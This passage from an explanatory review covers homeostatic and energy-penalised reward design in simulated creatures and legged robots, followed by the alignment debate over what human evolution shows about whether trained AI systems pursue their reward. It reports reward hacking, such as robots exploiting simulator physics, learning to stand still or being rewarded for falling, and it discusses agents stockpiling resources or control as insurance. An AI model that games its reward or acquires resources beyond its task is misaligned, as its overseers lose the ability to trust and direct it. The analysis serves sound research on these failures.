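- Others regulate one nutrient and ignore the other.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function by changing how the body processed food. For the second pattern, the body could turn a surplus of one nutrient into the one it lacked. For the third, it immediately discarded any excess of one nutrient. Changing the weight of each nutrient in the reward also changed the long-term diet. These results suggest that a designer can predict and adjust what such an agent eats over long periods. They are weaker evidence about why real species differ, because the researchers chose each set of body rules with a particular pattern in mind.

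The arena also shows that drive can be a poor measure of danger. A creature with nutrients at −0.95 and 0 has a drive of 0.90, while one with both at −0.7 has a drive of 0.98, so the reward function rates the first as better off. But without food, the first will die in about 17 seconds and the second in about 100. This happens because the drive sums the errors, so a good level of one nutrient offsets a dangerous level of the other, even though it does not prevent death. A designer can reduce the problem by raising the errors to a higher power, which makes the largest one dominate the sum.

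### Feeding a partner

An agent that regulates only its own body has no direct reason to care for anyone else's. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested what would give it such a reason, and they extended the experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They started from a study of capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it.

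In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of turning low at each step. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

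1. It had only its own drive. It rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short.
2. It could also observe the Partner's energy, which made almost no difference.
3. It could not observe the Partner, but its drive became its own plus half of the Partner's. It passed food often and both agents survived, though it sometimes fed a Partner that needed nothing.
4. It had both the observation and the coupled drive. It passed food mainly when the Partner was low.

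Observation gives the policy information about the Partner, but that information is useful only when coupling makes the reward depend on the Partner's condition. With both, the fourth version used the information to feed the Partner more efficiently.

The results were similar in two further worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved freely on a plane, but each had a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move. A stranded agent starved after about 300 steps unless its partner brought food. Only agents with coupled drives learned these rescues, which are more impressive than passing food in the first experiment, where the Possessor had only two actions.

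Yoshida and Man conclude that agents which regulate themselves need an added coupling before helpful behaviour will arise. The experiments support this only for their particular setup, in which the Possessor's episode also ends when the Partner starves. A reward of one point per step alive would therefore have given the Possessor a selfish reason to share. With the drive reward, a well-fed Possessor loses nothing when the episode ends, assuming that the learning algorithm counts nothing after that point, as is usual. This is the same gap as in the cliff example, where an agent can die while well fed without losing reward, except that here the Partner's starvation ends the episode.

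Ending the episode when one agent dies matters even more on the plane, where each agent may later need the other to rescue it. A survivor left to go on alone would eventually have an accident and starve, so its own drive would give it a reason to keep its partner alive. The survivor never experiences that loss because the episode ends first. Letting the survivor live on, or penalizing it when the episode ends, would show whether coupling is necessary or only the most direct remedy.

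The first experiments also gave the Possessor direct access to the Partner's internal state, which no real animal has. In 2025, Yoshida and Man replaced this with a crude facial expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression. It can then use the decoder to infer the Partner's energy, because both agents produce expressions in the same way.

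The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in the corridor. The ranges cover two versions, in which the Possessor observed either the Partner's expression or the energy level decoded from it.

| | Observation only | Coupled drives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 342–356 | 2,147 | 2,625–2,812 |
| Untrained decoder | 295–368 | 1,628 | 1,125–1,182 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never receives food lasts about 333 steps, so observation alone achieved almost nothing. Training the decoder clearly helped when the Possessor had both observation and coupled drives. With coupled drives only, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether training helped. The researchers were surprised that pairs with an untrained decoder survived. This may be because even a random decoder produces a number that changes with the Partner's energy, so in some runs the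 Possessor could lower its apparent drive by feeding the Partner.

Like genetic similarity in the cooperation games described earlier, the half weight is set by the designer to include another agent's welfare in the reward, and the learner discovers which actions improve that welfare. The experiments therefore explain how agents can learn to help once their rewards depend on each other's welfare, but not how that dependence arises.

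### Do bounded needs prevent hoarding?

A set point seems to protect against an agent that gathers energy without limit, and the formula for the return partly supports this. A drive can't be negative, so with β = 1 the return can never exceed D₀, the drive at the start. An agent at its set point can't increase its return further by changing its body's state. If the agent instead earned one point per meal, eating twice as fast would double its return.

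A bounded reward might also have changed the outcome in NEW TIES, where a parent with 900 units of energy lost 300 points by giving 300 units to its child. If the parent's set point had been 600, the same gift would have reduced its drive from 300 to 0 and earned it 300 points. But giving would be rewarded only when the parent had a surplus, and an agent that regulated its energy well would rarely have one.

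But the set point limits only what is inside the body, so an agent can still benefit from storing food outside it. Suppose a well-fed agent can store meals for the winter. Its chance of running out is 10% with 50 meals, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 150. If it loses 1,000 points when it runs out, its expected loss is 100, 10 or 1 points. The third batch of 50 meals reduces the expected loss by 9 points, a tenth as much as the second, but that is still a gain, so the agent keeps collecting.

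The stockpiling stops if storing food carries a penalty. At half a point per meal, a batch loses the agent 25 points, so the second batch is worthwhile and the third isn't. The bounded need and the penalty therefore limit the store together. Even then, some stockpiling is worthwhile when food is hard to find. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimise both homeostatic errors and a penalty for movement. When resources were sparse, they planned ahead, for example by stocking up. The same foresight makes an agent shiver before the cold, so a designer can't easily remove the stockpiling and keep the early shivering.

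Bounded needs are still an improvement over a reward for energy gained, because they remove the incentive to overeat and make each addition to a store worth less than the last. However, they do not limit how much food, territory or control an agent might acquire as insurance, especially in an uncertain world where acquiring it takes little effort.

### Who chooses the set points?

Someone designing a homeostatic reward still has to choose the variables, their set points, their weights and the shape of the curve, even though the reward looks less arbitrary than a list of points for particular tasks. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the exponents n and m as parameters that evolution could tune, and Hamidi and Deacon observe that homeostatic theories in general rely on evolution for these choices. The theory therefore explains how an animal learns to stay in balance,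 but not why that balance is the right one.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that bodily stability and survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that a parent may sacrifice both for its young. Their theory also leaves out rewards that aren't tied to a bodily variable, such as company or novelty.

Yoshida and Man reply that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because they determine whether the agent can keep functioning. This is a good answer for a physical machine, because a robot with an empty battery stops whatever its reward function contains, while nothing physical enforces a score of 10 points for a clean floor. It is less persuasive for their own simulations, where the researchers also chose the lethal limits. In the food-sharing experiment, they set the desired probability of high energy at 95% and defined the drive as the negative logarithm of the desired probability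 of the agent's current energy level, which gives 0.05 for high energy and 3.0 for low. They also made the Partner's drive count for half.

Lethal limits also don't determine the set points or weights. A battery fails at 0%, but the designer must still decide whether the robot should hold it at 60% or 90%, and how to weigh a low battery against an overheated motor. A designer could make these choices less arbitrary by adapting Yoshida's logarithmic reward, using the negative logarithm of the measured chance of survival as the drive. The most survivable state would become the set point, and the same measurements would determine the weights and the shape of the drive function. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives this approach some support, as it cites an argument that the drive function is compatible with survival curves from ecology.

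The measurements would hold only for the conditions in which the designer made them. A battery level that is safe beside a charger may be too low a kilometre away, so the drive would have to depend on the robot's surroundings as well as its body. A robot could also stay charged and cool without doing any of the work its owner bought it for.

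## Robots with batteries and energy costs

A designer can reward a robot for its work and account for energy with either a limit or a penalty. A limit stops the robot when its battery runs out, so the robot can waste energy as long as it recharges in time. A penalty subtracts points for the energy the robot uses, even when it has plenty left. This gives the robot a reason to save energy at every step, which can lead to efficient movement or to no movement at all.

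### A robot that returned to its charger

Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, evolved controllers for Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across. They tested every controller on the physical robot. At each step, the robot scored

Φ = V(1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. Both range from 0 to 1. A robot therefore scores well by turning its wheels fast and keeping away from walls. The formula has no term for a battery or a charger. It also doesn't require the robot to go anywhere, since spinning in the middle of the arena would score well.

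A program simulated the battery, because waiting for a real one to recharge would have made the experiment last about six years. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, regardless of the robot's speed. A patch of black floor under a tower of small lamps, in one corner of the 40 by 45 cm arena, recharged the battery instantly. A life ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. Robots scored nothing for steps on the black patch, and the program divided each robot's total score by 150 however long it lived.

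This made recharging valuable even though the fitness formula had no term for it. Suppose a robot earns 0.7 per step while driving. If it never recharges, its fitness is 0.7 × 50/150 = 0.23. If it recharges in time and lives for all 150 steps, its fitness approaches 0.7.

Each controller was a small neural network whose 102 adjustable numbers stayed fixed during its life. The program tested 100 controllers per generation, copied the higher-scoring ones more often, and added random changes. It ran for 240 generations over ten days. In roughly the last 90 generations, the best robots lived longer and spent less time on the charger.

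Floreano and Mondada then examined the best controller from the final generation. Starting on the charger, the robot drove off at nearly full speed and returned only when about a tenth of its charge was left, roughly five steps before the battery would have run out. Returning late raises the robot's score because each visit takes it into a corner where it scores nothing. In 150 steps, a robot that recharges every 45 steps makes three visits, while one that recharges every 25 makes five.

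In another test, they placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with at most six steps of charge left. It avoided the charging area when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. Because the starting points were the same, this is convincing evidence that the robot used its battery reading to decide when to return. When they switched off the lamps, it drove almost normally at first but circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps, probably searching for the light. It therefore seems to start heading back with about a third of its charge left.

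Floreano and Mondada describe finding the charger and returning on time as goals that the robot created for itself. The return is an emergent strategy, but the designers made it much easier to discover by putting a light above the charger and giving the network sensors for ambient light, floor brightness and battery level. They repeated the result from different starting weights in 150 generations. But when they put obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots never learned to recharge regularly, and when they added obstacles later, the best robots reached the charger from only a few starting positions. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations of recharging robots adapted very quickly to other important changes in their surroundings.

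Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness formula and instead copying the robots that lived longest. In this arena, that would probably have produced robots that parked on the black charging patch, where they could survive for all 150 steps. The battery limit worked well in the original experiment because the fitness formula gave parked robots almost no reward, so they had a reason to leave the charger.

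### Hunger that weakens instead of killing

Belikov's research agenda of September 2026 proposes a milder energy limit for simulated predators and prey. It is a plan for an experiment and reports no results. Eating would restore energy without earning any reward, and an agent with no energy left would go on living, but its movements would become weaker and less accurate:

new energy = energy − cost of the action + food, kept between 0 and a maximum

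actual movement = m(energy) × intended movement + σ(energy) × random noise

Here m shrinks and σ grows as energy falls. One suggested formula sets σ to the negative natural logarithm of the fraction of energy left, up to a fixed maximum. This gives no noise at full energy, a σ of 0.69 at half energy, and 2.3 at a tenth.

One candidate for the agents' reward is *empowerment*, which is high when an agent's actions have varied but predictable effects. An agent rewarded for empowerment would have an indirect reason to eat, because hunger would reduce its control over what happens next. Belikov wants to measure the energy level at which agents start chasing prey, much as Floreano and Mondada measured when their robot returned to its charger.

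The same rule could have the opposite effect on an agent rewarded for surprise, meaning errors in its own predictions. Such an agent might prefer to stay hungry because the noise in its movements would keep surprising it. Belikov warns that rewards for surprise can make agents stare at random noise, and here an agent could produce the noise itself by not eating. To help detect this, the agenda includes a comparison in which low energy no longer affects movement. It also compares stationary food with prey that tries to escape, since an agent might chase prey out of interest rather than hunger.

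### Gaits from an energy penalty

Khepera's battery drained at a constant rate, so driving slowly would have saved nothing. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, instead made every movement count against the robot. They trained networks in simulation and then ran them on the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The reward at each step was

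r = −20 × |forward speed − target speed| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20 × target speed

Power is the torque at each joint multiplied by that joint's speed, summed over all 12 motors. The last term is a survival bonus, which the robot receives until it falls. The reward doesn't specify which foot should move when, but a different gait emerged at each of the three target speeds.

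| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre | Energy per metre with a programmed gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, lifting one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The comparison controller in the last column follows a fixed sequence of footfalls and does not directly minimise energy. The learned gait saves a lot of energy at low speed and hardly any at high speed.

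The energy penalty was a small part of the reward. If the figures in the table are in joules, trotting at about 0.97 m/s takes roughly 40 watts, which reduces the reward by 1.6 points per step, compared with a survival bonus of 18. The penalty was still necessary because without it, the robots tapped their feet on the ground very rapidly, which was inefficient and could have burned out real motors.

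The energy penalty was not enough either. When Fu and colleagues trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. Stable gaits required slightly uneven terrain, which also made the robots lift their feet higher. The program also ended an episode if the robot's body dropped below 28 cm or tilted too far, which ruled out crawling.

The energy penalty makes an efficient gait more rewarding, but it doesn't guarantee that the learning algorithm will find it. When the researchers trained one network for all speeds, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, even though trotting wastes energy at high speed. They had to train a separate network for each of the three speeds, then use those networks to teach a single one.

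Fu and colleagues also compare their robot with animals using the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by gravity times hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to change gait at similar Froude numbers. The robot's values for its three gaits were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. The researchers largely determined these values by choosing the target speeds, but the robot did use gaits similar to a sheep's at similar Froude numbers. Three speeds are too few to show exactly where the robot would switch gaits.

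Saving energy may not be the main reason animals change gait. *DeepTransition* (2023) trained simulated four-legged robots and found that switching from a walk to a trot on flat ground saved energy and reduced the risk of falling. When the robots had to cross a series of gaps, they switched from trotting to leaping with all four legs at once. Of the criteria the study compared, only the risk of falling improved in both settings. This is compatible with the A1 results, because Fu and colleagues rewarded their robot for staying upright as well as for saving energy. They tested removing the energy penalty, but not the survival bonus.

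### Falling down and standing still

An energy penalty can make it worthwhile for a robot to fall over. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 10. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100, while falling at once is worth −10. Unless finishing its task earned a reward, the robot would do better to fall immediately even if it could finish in 11 steps, which would lose it about 10.5 points.

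The A1 would have had the same problem without its survival bonus. Every other term in the reward is a penalty on average, so even perfect trotting would lose points. At a target of 0.9 m/s, the approximate rewards per step are:

| Behaviour | Without the survival bonus | With the survival bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Already fallen, episode over | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | −18 | 0 |
| Trotting at the target speed | −1.6 | +16.4 |

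According to the formula, the best policy without the bonus would be to fall as soon as possible. Fu and colleagues did not observe this, because they included the bonus throughout. With the bonus, trotting scores higher than falling. The bonus also exactly cancels the penalty for standing still, because both are 20 times the target speed.

Fu and colleagues observed the opposite failure around round 500 of 15,000 training rounds, when their robot first learned to stand still and use very little energy. Later it began to move forward, at a slightly higher energy penalty. The formula helps explain this sequence, since thrashing about without getting anywhere earns less than zero, standing still earns zero, and successful trotting earns about 16 points per step.

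A larger bonus can remove that incentive. The robot receives the bonus whether it stands or walks, so the bonus alone doesn't favour either. Walking, however, carries a risk of falling, and a fall ends all future bonuses. Say that walking earns 1 point per step more than standing, after the energy penalty, and that the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step it walks. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

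| Bonus per step | Return from standing | Return from walking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 151 |

With a bonus of 2, the robot earns more by standing still. If practice reduced the chance of falling to 0.1% per step, walking would be worth 273 points, much more than standing still, but a robot that stands still gets no practice. The designer therefore needs a bonus large enough to make staying upright worthwhile, but small enough that an unsteady robot will still try to walk.

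### What later robots needed

More recent work confirms that an energy penalty can replace detailed instructions about how to walk. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained the Go2, another four-legged robot, to follow speed commands on stairs, slopes and rough ground. The reward combined a term for matching the commanded speed with an energy penalty. The robot also needed a map of the surrounding terrain and limits on its posture and motors.

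They then removed one part at a time. The *cost of transport* is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. A value of 0.28 means that moving the robot one metre takes 28% of the energy needed to lift it one metre.

| Version | Cost of transport on flat ground | Difficulty of terrain reached | Steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
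| No energy penalty | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| No terrain map | Walked too little to measure | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| No limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Added rules for foot contact and time in the air | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

The robot trotted with the energy penalty and bounded without it. When bounding, it used about four times as much energy but could handle harder terrain. Adding rules about how the feet should move, based on the designers' intuitions about good walking, made the robot less efficient and less capable on rough ground.

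An energy penalty also suppressed movement in the robot without a terrain map, which barely walked. Kordos and colleagues argue that a map lets a robot spend extra energy only where the ground requires it. Without one, a robot can't tell in advance when a high step will be worthwhile.

The robot trained without the limits was the least efficient, even though it still had an energy penalty. It had learned to exploit the simulator with movements far beyond what the real motors could safely do. To enforce the limits, the program treats each violation as a partial death, which reduces the reward for that step and every later one. This deters the robot only if it expects positive rewards. If it expected to lose points, it would benefit from breaking the limits, just as the robot in the earlier example benefits from falling. The design reduces this danger because the reward for matching the commanded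 speed is never negative and the energy penalty grows gradually during training.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as energy use. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalises only the work that motors put into a movement, and not the energy they absorb when they slow a leg down, because absorbing energy helps a robot stay stable. Suppose a joint puts in 10 joules to push off and absorbs 6 on landing:

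- Fu and colleagues' formula subtracts the absorbed energy and counts 4 joules, as if the motor could recover all of it.
- Kordos and colleagues add both amounts and count 16.
- The humanoid study counts 10.

All three formulas give zero when a robot stands still, although a real motor can draw current just to hold a joint in place. They are therefore proxies for battery use. The reward in the humanoid study also needed a penalty for having both feet in the air, because the robot could otherwise hop repeatedly instead of walking.

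### How large should the penalty be?

A simulated fish shows what happens when an energy penalty is too small or too large. Malik, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents*, trained a virtual zebrafish larva to catch prey in a round arena. It moves in short bursts of an eighth of a second and can turn its eyes inward, which lets it judge distance where their fields of view overlap. Its reward at each burst is

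r = 10 for a capture − speed cost − turning cost − eye cost + a very small reward for getting closer to prey

The speed penalty is 0.01 points for each mm/s above 1.5 mm/s, so slow swimming has no penalty. The fish loses 0.035 points for a burst at its top speed of 5 mm/s, and the reward for one capture offsets about 286 such bursts, or 36 seconds of fast swimming. The fish has no energy store and can't starve.

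With these small penalties, the simulated fish hunted much like a real one. It turned its eyes inward when it detected prey and relaxed them after eating. Each of its last few bursts before a capture roughly halved the angle to its prey, as in real larvae. The reward function specifies neither behavior. It even penalizes turning the eyes inward, so the fish had to learn that the better view outweighed the penalty.

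Malik and colleagues then varied one cost at a time. The fish moved excessively and less like a real larva when the costs were too low, and its pursuit of prey broke down when they were too high. At intermediate levels, a penalty on fast swimming made the fish vary its speed more and swim fast only when it needed to.

Malik and colleagues interpret zebrafish hunting as the best balance between the energy it takes and the information it provides. Their simulation shows that such a balance can produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that real fish weigh energy in these proportions, because the team found the baseline settings by trial and error, compared only the best of ten training runs with real fish in detail, and included eye movements and strike success rates taken from real larvae.

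A robot can also appear efficient because it does less. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) accounts for this by comparing only attempts in which the robot climbed the same number of steps. As the weight on energy rose from 0 to 8, the energy needed to climb one step fell from 740 to 505 joules. Most of the drop in reliability occurred at low weights, and reliability then held steady until the weight became large. The physical robot used a weight of 4 and climbed both of its steps in 8 out of 10 trials.

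Finding such a weight takes many training runs, and a number like 4 has no obvious physical meaning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, give the robot an energy budget instead. Their learning algorithm maximises

expected return − λ × (expected energy use − budget)

and adjusts λ as it learns. If the robot exceeds its budget, λ rises and energy becomes more expensive. If it stays within the budget, λ falls towards zero, and saving more energy earns little or nothing. The designer can therefore choose a budget in physical units and let the program find the penalty that enforces it.

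On BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot, Huang and colleagues report that this method used about 2.3 times less energy than standard reinforcement learning with a shaped reward, and about six times less than a controller that plans its movements ahead. The robot stepped more lightly and kept its knees straighter. Its gait emerged less freely than the A1's, because the design also required symmetrical movement and gave the robot a reference motion to follow. A motionless robot stays within almost any energy budget, so the designer still has to reward walking.

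## Human evolution as evidence about survival and proxies

Selection for survival and reproduction shaped humans over far more generations than the few hundred that a simulation of evolving creatures may run, and in a world nobody designed. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often cite human evolution as evidence about training by reward, but they draw opposite lessons. Some point to contraception, which lets people have sex without spreading their genes, while others point to the eight billion people now alive.

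### The argument in premises

*Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an individual's genes spread, both through its own offspring and through relatives that it helps. The argument from human evolution runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, status and children, and hardly anyone whose aim is to spread genes.
3. In our ancestors' conditions, acting on these wants usually spread a person's genes. In new conditions, such as those with contraception, it often doesn't, and people act on the wants anyway.
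4. A process that selects for one thing can therefore produce an agent that pursues another.
5. Training an AI system on a reward is a process of this kind, so the system need not pursue its reward.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue about this argument, explains that people give it so much weight because it concerns the only known case of a process that created general intelligence.

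Premise 2 is the easiest to defend. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares imagines an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but almost everyone else would find it abhorrent. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving their children if they lost their genomes.

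The box world suggests why selection would produce such people, since an agent with limited foresight can do better by valuing useful things directly than by aiming at the final measure of success. A comment on Soares's essay adds that evolutionary psychologists have long taken this view. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described brains as collections of specific adaptations that track things such as food, mates and kin, and rejected the idea that brains maximise fitness.

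Soares also expects the future to be bad for us if an AI system values human good only in the way that people value genetic fitness, a conclusion he admits is more controversial. Two similar aims can lead an agent to the same actions when it has few options, but to very different ones when it has many.

### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that premise 1 is loose shorthand. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light ones. For simplicity, a single gene controls colour, and each moth has two copies of it. Two light copies are present in 36 moths, one light and one dark in 48, and two dark in 16. The breeder picks all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 with one of each and 8 with two dark copies, and each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

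| | Light version | Dark version |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before | 120 | 80 |
| Copies after | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies after ÷ copies before) | 45 | 32.5 |
| Share of all copies | 60% → 67.5% | 40% → 32.5% |

The breeder wanted light moths and wasn't trying to raise fitness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured the light version. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness used in biology and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

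In the wild, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones took over again when pollution fell. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes first the toxin and then the antidote. A new toxin-maker can then invade. Sotala concludes that human minds had no single, constant target to adopt. Selection did favour caring about one's children, and most people still care about them. Sotala thinks the comparison with evolution is, if anything, mildly reassuring, because someone who trains an AI system can keep the criterion constant.

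A critic who replied to Sotala accepts the biology but not the conclusion. The critic argues that the breeder chose a colour first, and fitness followed from that choice. In the sooty cities, the surroundings changed first, and dark moths spread *because* they survived and reproduced better, so reproduction explains every change of colour in the wild moths. This seems right, but it is still accurate to say either that selection favoured light, then dark, then light moths, or that it favoured matching the background throughout. We can't determine what a trained agent will pursue by choosing between these descriptions.

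Sotala's contrast with AI also depends on that choice. The critic notes that when Go programs train against each other, a tactic may earn rewards at first and stop earning them once opponents adapt. Sotala answers that the program is still rewarded for winning, whereas selection on the bacteria reversed direction. But selection favored the bacteria that left the most descendants at every stage of the cycle, just as training always rewarded the program that won.

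Reward may itself be a measure in Sotala's sense. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't assume capable trained systems will aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers, for example, reward without pizza to pizza without reward. On his view, rewards determine how training changes an agent, but the agent need not care about them. If so, treating fitness as a measure strengthens the analogy between evolution and reinforcement learning, and Sotala's distinction is less reassuring than he suggests.

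Turner later limited his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, but even these methods might produce an agent that plans for reward. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* notes that evolution can't plan, yet it produced people who plan several moves ahead to win at Go.

### Contraception and family size

The usual evidence for premise 3 is contraception. Sotala quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who describes contraception as part of a recent burst of technology that broke the link between what humans want and genetic fitness. Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern contraception. He cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers,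 who can put children to work, have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden.

Sotala infers that people have always weighed children against other things and still do. In a 2022 survey he cites, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

This is good evidence against a sudden change in what people want, but weaker evidence that those wants still serve fitness. A forager who can carry only one small child may leave more surviving descendants by not raising a second, so even infanticide can fit what selection favours. A wealthy couple who could raise six children but choose to have one may want the same things as the forager, but their choice passes on fewer of their genes than they could have.

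Sotala agrees that a behaviour created by selection can continue after its consequences change. But he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect a trained AI system to drift so far that its original goal becomes unrecognisable. Contraception doesn't support that claim, because people who use it still want recognisably human things.

### What human numbers show

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges the outcome by genetic success rather than by what individuals want. He argues that human genes have been enormously successful, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. *The Selfish Machine* reports that humans and their livestock make up over 96% of the total mass of mammals, although the livestock don't carry human genes.

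Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, there might be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that died out this way. He recognises that this evidence is problematic, because nobody would be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had done the same.

His critics reply that selection within a species favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose a gene helps its carriers to outbreed their neighbours but damages the food supply for everyone. It could spread from 1% of a population to 100% while the population falls from 10,000 to 2,000. Selection favours this gene at every step, even though the species does badly if success is measured by the number of individuals. One critic also objects that people can call any outcome a success if they choose the measure afterwards.

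Cannell answers that humans are not a failure so far by any reasonable measure. Some commenters point to falling birth rates. But another commenter puts the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and expects groups with higher fertility to replace those with lower fertility.

Cannell is right that indirect wants kept serving reproduction while human abilities grew enormously, which counts against any claim that proxies *must* fail as an agent becomes more capable. But the success he describes is an average over a population. A population can persist even if many individuals have wants that keep them from reproducing, because others reproduce enough to replace them. If a company deploys a million copies of one trained network, the copies have no such variety, so a flaw that appears in new conditions would appear in all of them.

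### Selection over genomes and learning within a life

Cannell argues that evolution and reinforcement learning belong at different levels, because evolution produced brains that themselves learn from rewards. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI systems that learn as brains do, thinks evolution can count as reinforcement learning under a broad definition. But he agrees that AI training is much more like learning within a lifetime. Training updates a network every second or faster, while human evolution makes an update about once every 20 years.

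The choice of level changes what contraception shows:

| | Evolution as the trainer | The brain as the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Success in spreading genes | The brain's own rewards, such as those for eating when hungry |
| What changes | The genome | The brain, throughout life |
| Meaning of contraception | People don't pursue the signal | People still pursue something their brains reward |

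In the right-hand column, contraception is an example of the aim gap. The brain's rewards are proxies for reproduction, much like the rewards that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. A couple who use contraception can still get the reward for sex, so their behaviour is not evidence that a learner will abandon its own reward function. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because step 5 is about a learner abandoning its reward function.

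Other human behaviour is better evidence. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would reward the drug strongly, but they avoid it because of what they have learned. Some people with a drinking problem take medicine that changes how their bodies respond to alcohol, which Byrnes compares to an agent editing its own reward function.

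In a discussion of Cannell's essay, Byrnes also separated several claims that the two sides had run together:

- **An agent will not *necessarily* want its reward.** He thinks human evolution supports this. Many people who understand genetic fitness, and know that donating eggs or sperm would increase theirs, still don't donate.
- **An agent *cannot* want its reward.** He thinks human evolution refutes this, since somebody somewhere almost certainly does try to maximise their genetic fitness.
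- **An agent will *probably* fail badly at what its reward was meant to achieve.** He declines to give a probability without knowing more about the learning algorithm, and doubts that evolution is similar enough to supply one.
- **Wanting something close to the reward is good enough.** He thinks this depends on how far the two can come apart, and expects them to diverge further as an agent gains the power to invent technology and reshape the world.

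Cannell disputed the use of humans as evidence for even the first claim. People lived for the success of their children and kin thousands of years before biologists defined inclusive fitness, and he counts that as wanting fitness in every sense that matters. But his example fits the last claim better, because a person can want thriving grandchildren without wanting copies of particular genes.

The first claim, that selection can produce agents with other aims, needs only one clear example, so it doesn't matter whether humans are typical. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* records the objection that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which make up more of life than people do. That objection matters for estimating how often selection produces such agents.

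### Is a simple reward enough?

Other researchers look at animals and are hopeful about what simple signals can produce. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, it needs perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again, and social skills to mislead rivals about where the nuts are. Nobody has to set a separate goal for each ability. Silver and colleagues think many other rewards, including one for survival time, would produce similar abilities in a rich enough world.

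Their evidence from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead. Researchers had treated such skills as separate problems and struggled to combine them.

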